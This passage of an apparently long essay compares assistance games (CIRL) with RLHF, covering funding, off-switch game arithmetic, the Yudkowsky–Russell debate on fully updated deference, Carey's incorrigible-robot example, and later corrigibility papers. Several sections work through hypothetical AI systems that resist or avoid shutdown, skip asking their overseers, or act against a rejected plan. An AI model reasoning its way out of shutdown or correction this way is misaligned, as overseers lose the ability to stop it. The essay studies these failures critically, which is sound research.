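| Openness to criticism | Public papers and, for CIRL, public reviews | Public arguments, but less formal review | Some detailed papers, but many private methods and reward models |
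| Open Philanthropy's grants | $1.1 million a year for CHAI at launch, $2.4 million after 2021 | $1.25 million a year for MIRI from 2017, and about $7.1 million for Redwood Research | $10 million a year for OpenAI from 2017 |

The laboratory route looks fastest partly because laboratories had the easiest task. A company only needed a method that made its models more useful, and it could tell within weeks whether people liked the answers. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. CHAI wanted a machine that would stay safe as it became more capable, and ratings from 40 contractors can't show whether a machine will do that.

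RLHF also spread quickly by being less faithful to the assistance game, since it lacks the parts that make the game hard to compute. If a laboratory had kept those parts in 2017, it would probably have produced another small simulation. For a funder who cares about a particular safety property, a method that spreads quickly without that property may be worth very little.

The laboratories' record on openness is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues openly reported that they had trained on the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. But Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies had rarely released their reward models or let outsiders evaluate them properly, even though companies use these models to turn people's judgments into a training target. Outsiders can check the CIRL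 proofs for mistakes on their own, but they need a company's permission to check its private reward model.

The grants are difficult to compare because they paid for different things. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. It expected much of the benefit to come from its relationship with OpenAI, including a seat on the board. OpenAI had other rich backers, so the money probably made less difference to its research than CHAI's launch grant made to CHAI. Good Ventures describes the Redwood grant, $10.7 million over 18 months, as general support for a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI. The grant paid for Redwood's own research, not specifically for spreading Berkeley's ideas. At that rate, Redwood cost about three times as much per year as CHAI did after its renewal.

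Access to large models was the laboratories' clearest advantage, but it mattered less at first than later. The 2017 experiments needed at most five hours of human feedback per task and ran on standard games and simulations, so a well-equipped university group could have done them. By 2022 the advantage was owning GPT-3, since the additional training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

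Since then, companies have released large models that anyone can train further. One of Lambert's examples, Tülu 3 405B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that ran the whole recipe on a model Meta had given away. A university center with a moderate budget could now try to build an assistance-game chatbot on such a model, at least at a smaller size. Hardly anyone has done so, and lack of access is a weaker explanation for this than it was in 2022.

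## Whether the theory's own difficulties limited its spread

The theory itself might explain why so few people build on assistance games, if lack of access to large models no longer does. Critics say that the machine may stop deferring to people, that nobody can infer people's values from their behavior, and that the games are too hard to solve. Safety researchers have argued most about deference, but the difficulty of solving the games explains the slow spread much better.

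### Deference fades as the machine learns

A robot in the off-switch game lets its owner veto a plan because it is unsure whether the plan is good. That reason weakens as the robot learns. Suppose the robot that could clear out the garage has watched its owner for months, and has raised its probability that she will be pleased from 0.6 to 0.99. The payoffs are still +50 if she is pleased and −40 if she isn't.

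- Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 40 = 49.1.
- Waiting for an owner who makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time is worth 0.9 × 49.5 − 0.1 × 0.4, or about 44.5.

The robot therefore clears the garage without asking. At 0.6, it would have waited for any owner who erred less than about 35 percent of the time, but now it would wait only if she erred less than 0.8 percent of the time.

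This is partly desirable, because a good helper shouldn't need permission for everything. But 0.99 is the robot's own estimate. If the true chance is only 0.5, acting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 20.5, but the robot still acts because its estimate is wrong. Russell acknowledged a commercial version of the problem in 2020, when he wrote that economic pressure for efficiency tends to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

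The robot may not ask even an owner who never errs. Her veto is now worth only 49.5 − 49.1 = 0.4, so the robot should skip the question if answering it would inconvenience her by more than that. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, both from CHAI, discussed this kind of inconvenience in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). They imagined a household robot that would be very safe but almost useless because it asks before it picks up each mug and touches each cushion.

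Freedman and Gleave also considered games that last many rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is worse than doing nothing, but it has 99 rounds left to learn about the second, so it stays on. They fix this by letting the person also say "wait." If she still chooses "off," the robot can infer that neither action is worth taking.

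They concluded that small, reasonable changes to the model can break the result, but that the failures are often mild. The disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and seldom carry out the plan the person has just rejected.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection is broader. *Problem of fully updated deference* grants that an uncertain machine might prefer shutdown to acting on its best guess, but points out that it could instead find out what people want and then act on that. Suppose a machine thinks that people have one of three goals, each equally likely. Achieving the right goal is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. If the machine shut down, people working alone would get 40. Finding out which goal is right would reduce the payoff by 5.

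| The machine's options | Value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Guess a goal and pursue it | 33 |
| Shut down and leave the job to people | 40 |
| Stay on, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 95 |

The case for deference rests on comparing only the first two rows. A machine that also considers the third has a reason to avoid shutdown, and it can see this before it has learned anything. Its designers could try to prevent this by making it believe that it can never learn the right goal. But then it would have no reason to defer to people, because it could learn nothing about that goal from their behavior, even when they reached for the switch.

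In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell replied that the argument depends on a bad prior. If one of the three goals is correct, people are best off when the machine stays on, because they get 95 instead of 40. The danger is that their true goal isn't on the list, in which case the machine still calculates 95 but people may lose everything they care about. Russell added that if the machine's final goal were only 0.1 percent off, people would probably still do far better than they could alone.

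Yudkowsky answered that people shouldn't expect the error to be small. In his view, any learning rule that anyone can now write down would end up far from human values even after using all the evidence, and the machine wouldn't let people change the rule. Russell also said that the machine would ask before it went on observing, unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless. Asking helps while the machine can still learn from the answer, but not if it is confidently wrong.

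Yudkowsky seems right that being unsure which of several goals is correct doesn't protect anyone if all of them are wrong. His argument is much less convincing as proof that assistance games must fail, because it assumes that nobody will find a good enough prior. Russell conceded in the 2020 report that a machine with a wrong prior can resist shutdown. He also listed two open questions there, whether some universal prior could avoid the problem and whether there is a tradeoff between a strong prior, which makes a machine useful, and a weak one, which keeps it safe.

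### A plus sign in the wrong place

An ordinary programming mistake can have the same effect as a wrong prior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with support from MIRI, works through an example. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

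The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ. In 5 percent of all games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and people lose 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, while people can gain at most 2 in any game. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot treats the order to stop as evidence about θ, and no value of θ makes it prefer stopping to carrying on.

Carey then forced the robot to obey the switch. People could now get an average of 0.9, since a working robot earns 1 and a faulty one shuts down harmlessly. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the switch works if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down isn't a good fix either, because a large reward makes a working robot shut down too. A reward that only matches what the robot would have earned by continuing fails whenever avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

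Carey recommended making shutdown depend on one small, carefully checked component, so that designers don't have to get an entire prior right. This sensible advice weakens the practical case for assistance games, because an engineer who needs a separate shutdown mechanism anyway has one less reason to adopt a difficult theory meant to produce deference.

### When the machine knows more

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. CHAI researchers dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which describes an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is for old or new systems. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

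| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

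The person and the machine could avoid this if either could tell the other everything, because the better informed of the two could then make the decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or letting them exchange short messages can each make the machine defer less often. This is worrying because the systems that people most need to be able to switch off are likely to know a lot that their users don't.

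Other recent papers rely on more than uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the game by Garber and colleagues and shows that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in the one-round version. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. This means no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring the instruction, whereas a machine facing an ordinary penalty of, say, 1,000 points would disobey for a task worth 1,001.

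Benavoli and colleagues still consider uncertainty necessary when people make mistakes. In their earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in her risotto from a few comparisons and tracks where its estimate is uncertain. A standard neural network gives a single prediction for each recipe, so it has no measure of uncertainty to use in deciding when to ask.

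There is little sign that any of these objections kept assistance games out of products, since companies adopted RLHF even though it offers no guarantee of deference. The objections probably did more to discourage safety researchers, who cared about such a guarantee and might otherwise have worked on the theory. Fully updated deference seems to have been one of their most common reasons for doubting the theory.

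### Behavior doesn't reveal values on its own

A man buys cigarettes every morning. He may enjoy smoking, or he may badly want to quit and keep failing. A machine that only watches him can't tell which, because it has to infer both what he wants and how well he pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior, so that p(R) is whatever the person does. They prove that every possible reward fits every possible behavior, given a suitable planner. For the smoker, these three explanations all fit perfectly:

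- He is fully rational, and the only thing he values is doing exactly what he does.
- He values the opposite, and always picks the worst option by his own standards.
- He values nothing and follows a fixed script.

More observation can't help, since the theorem already assumes that the machine can predict him perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in ambiguous cases, makes things worse. Each explanation on the list needs only a description of his behavior and a few extra words, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of his desires and weaknesses is longer. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both his values and his planning.

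The machine therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann think such assumptions exist, because people often agree on when someone is being irrational. An assistance game already includes such an assumption in its model of how a person with each possible θ would act. The theorem shows how much the game depends on that model, but doesn't refute the game.

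Berkeley researchers have tested what happens when a machine's model of human behavior is wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a machine can infer people's rewards very badly if it assumes they make only random mistakes when they are in fact shortsighted. This happened in a driving simulation, among other tests. But a machine given the right type of bias and the wrong details often did much better than one that assumed random mistakes.

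Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof builds this case by changing her behavior at exactly the points where the machine observes her, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further assumption, the damage has a limit:

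average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive constant that depends on how smoothly her behavior changes with her values. The assumption roughly means that if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better can't cause her to choose vanilla. Many common biases satisfy this assumption, though there are simple exceptions. In Hong and colleagues' tests, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. However, they assume that the right model of a person would identify a single reward, so they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's question of how to find that model.

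This problem can't by itself explain why companies chose RLHF, because RLHF also assumes a simple rule for how people choose. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed, but their judgments were still useful. Benavoli and colleagues add that a contractor forced to choose between two answers she can't compare may choose differently the next time, and so look irrational to the machine. But an assistance game needs a model of how someone behaves throughout a task as she reacts to the machine, which is much harder to get right than RLHF's model of how she compares two answers.

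### Solving the games

The 2016 theorem turned an assistance game into a POMDP, but even a small one can have millions of rules to compare in each round, each assigning the person an action for every possible reward. The 2018 Bellman update by Malik and colleagues shortens this search. Because the person knows her own reward, the solver can work out her best action separately for each reward, given a plan for the robot. With 5 actions and 10 rewards, that takes about 50 checks per robot plan instead of nearly ten million. The solver still has to plan over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described this kind of planning as intractable for a robot that has to respond while it works.

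*AssistanceZero*, which Cassidy Laidlaw and seven co-authors presented at the ICML conference in 2025, describes an assistant that helps someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft but can't see that person's plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, too many for a computer to keep a probability for each.

Laidlaw and colleagues started from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. They trained the network to also predict what the person will do next and what reward different actions will bring. The search uses these predictions to look ahead while the goal is still uncertain. If someone has laid most of a wall, for example, the assistant can finish the wall and leave the roof until it has more evidence about the goal.

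In simulations, the assistant did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without look-ahead search. In a study with real people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But the assistant trained with a computer model of a human builder, so its success depends on how closely that model matches real people. Building a house from blocks is also a much clearer task than most chatbot requests.

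The result bears on Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knows how to give reward uncertainty to a deep learning system. Russell replied in 2022 that AlphaZero was partly an old-fashioned search program. Three years later, *AssistanceZero* also combined search with deep learning, which supports Russell's reply. The result doesn't address Yudkowsky's further point that specifying a goal is much easier inside a game than in the outside world.

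### Two proofs from 2026

According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the 2018 method and *AssistanceZero* work well in tests, but neither comes with a proof that it learns to play optimally. The paper provides such a guarantee for a simpler, repeated version of the game, in which the person's preference can change from round to round.

Even this game, with 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The researchers simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a table that lists one response for each action the person might take. Once the table is fixed, the person can choose the action whose response serves her best. Each new entry adds less value when the table already has many good ones, a property called submodularity. Computer scientists have fast methods for finding good solutions to problems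 with this property.

Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomized algorithms can solve a large class of hard problems (RP = NP), which is an open question. Learning can also be slow, since halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players agree on a code in advance.

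These limits matter for real assistants. The person also has to follow an algorithm that recalculates her policy from all her past preferences, and few users will do that. The theorem doesn't cover preferences that change in response to what the assistant does. The paper acknowledges a gift from Coefficient Giving to support CHAI's work, so the funder was still helping to pay for research on assistance games ten years after the first paper.

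The games in which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot can identify the goal in one step are also quick to solve exactly. With 10 goals and 5 actions for each player, their method takes on the order of 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 steps. This works only if the person can signal each goal clearly without losing any reward. The block-building game meets this condition because someone who wants an L can add the next block on top or at the side equally well. In the paperclip game, the more informative choice gives the person slightly less reward on her own turn, so the condition isn't met.

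Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot can also draw a strong conclusion from a very small difference in expected points. With settings used in their charts, and a robot that starts out 99 percent confident that the person wants an L, their formulas imply that someone who wants an L expects about 1.76 points from adding a block on top and 1.74 from adding it at the side. An ideally rational person who adds it at the side must therefore want the other shape, but a real person might not notice a difference of 0.02 points.

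The paper acknowledges earlier doubts about robots that assume people are trying to teach them. It replies that such a robot at least responds more to the person's actions, which gives her more control. This argument is good in a game with two shapes, but the paper tests the method only in simulation.

### Trying it with language models

An assistant in Minecraft can describe a goal block by block, but a language model has to deal with goals that nobody listed in advance. "Open-Universe Assistance Games," the 2025 paper from Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, handles this with a system that uses a language model to suggest possible goals in ordinary words, then revises their probabilities as the conversation goes on. The researchers tested it with simulated users on grocery shopping and household tasks.

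This comes closer to Russell's idea than RLHF does, because the assistant tracks what a particular user might want while it is helping her. But the language model also supplies the list of goals and the guesses about how someone with each goal would talk. If the list never includes her real goal, the system has the wrong-prior problem in a new form.

Dragan and several colleagues avoid inferring a goal. In "Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans," which the review entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists among its outputs, they train a coding assistant to leave programmers with more control over what happens next. It fills in code the programmer would almost certainly have written and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make. The training uses existing text, so nobody has to compare answers or specify a reward.

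This method gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the assistant doesn't try to infer what the programmer values. It also needs much less computation than planning over beliefs. But it gives up part of what made the assistance game attractive, because an assistant that only protects the programmer's options can't work out that she would gladly let it make a boring decision for her.

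### Reasons people gave, and guesses

The timing strongly favored RLHF. InstructGPT came out three years before the Minecraft assistant and four years before the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games. When companies needed a way to make language models helpful, RLHF already worked on such models, while assistance games had been tested mainly on small problems.

Researchers have given several reasons for not using the full theory. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that planning in the POMDP version takes too much computation for practical problems. Hong and colleagues report that researchers who infer rewards usually prefer a single best estimate to a full probability distribution, because a single estimate works better on large problems. But using one removes the uncertainty that an assistance game depends on. Leike and colleagues objected in 2018 that someone still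 has to write the prior.

These difficulties may have decided what companies did, but this is only a guess. No company has said publicly that it tried to train a chatbot as a player in an assistance game and gave up. We also cannot know whether OpenAI would have used something like *AssistanceZero* if it had existed in 2018. By 2022, companies had contractors, software and staff for collecting comparisons, which probably made them less willing to switch, but I know of no company document that gives this as a reason.

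The difficulty of finding exact solutions is also a weaker explanation than it seems. Nobody can solve chess or Go exactly, and RLHF isn't guaranteed to find the best possible chatbot. Engineers needed only a good approximation. DeepMind published one of the main ingredients, AlphaZero, in 2017, but more than seven years passed before anyone adapted it to assistance games on a large scale. The difficulty of modeling people and running the experiments surely caused part of the delay. But CHAI published little on the subject after 2020, so the methods may also have come late because so few people were working on them.
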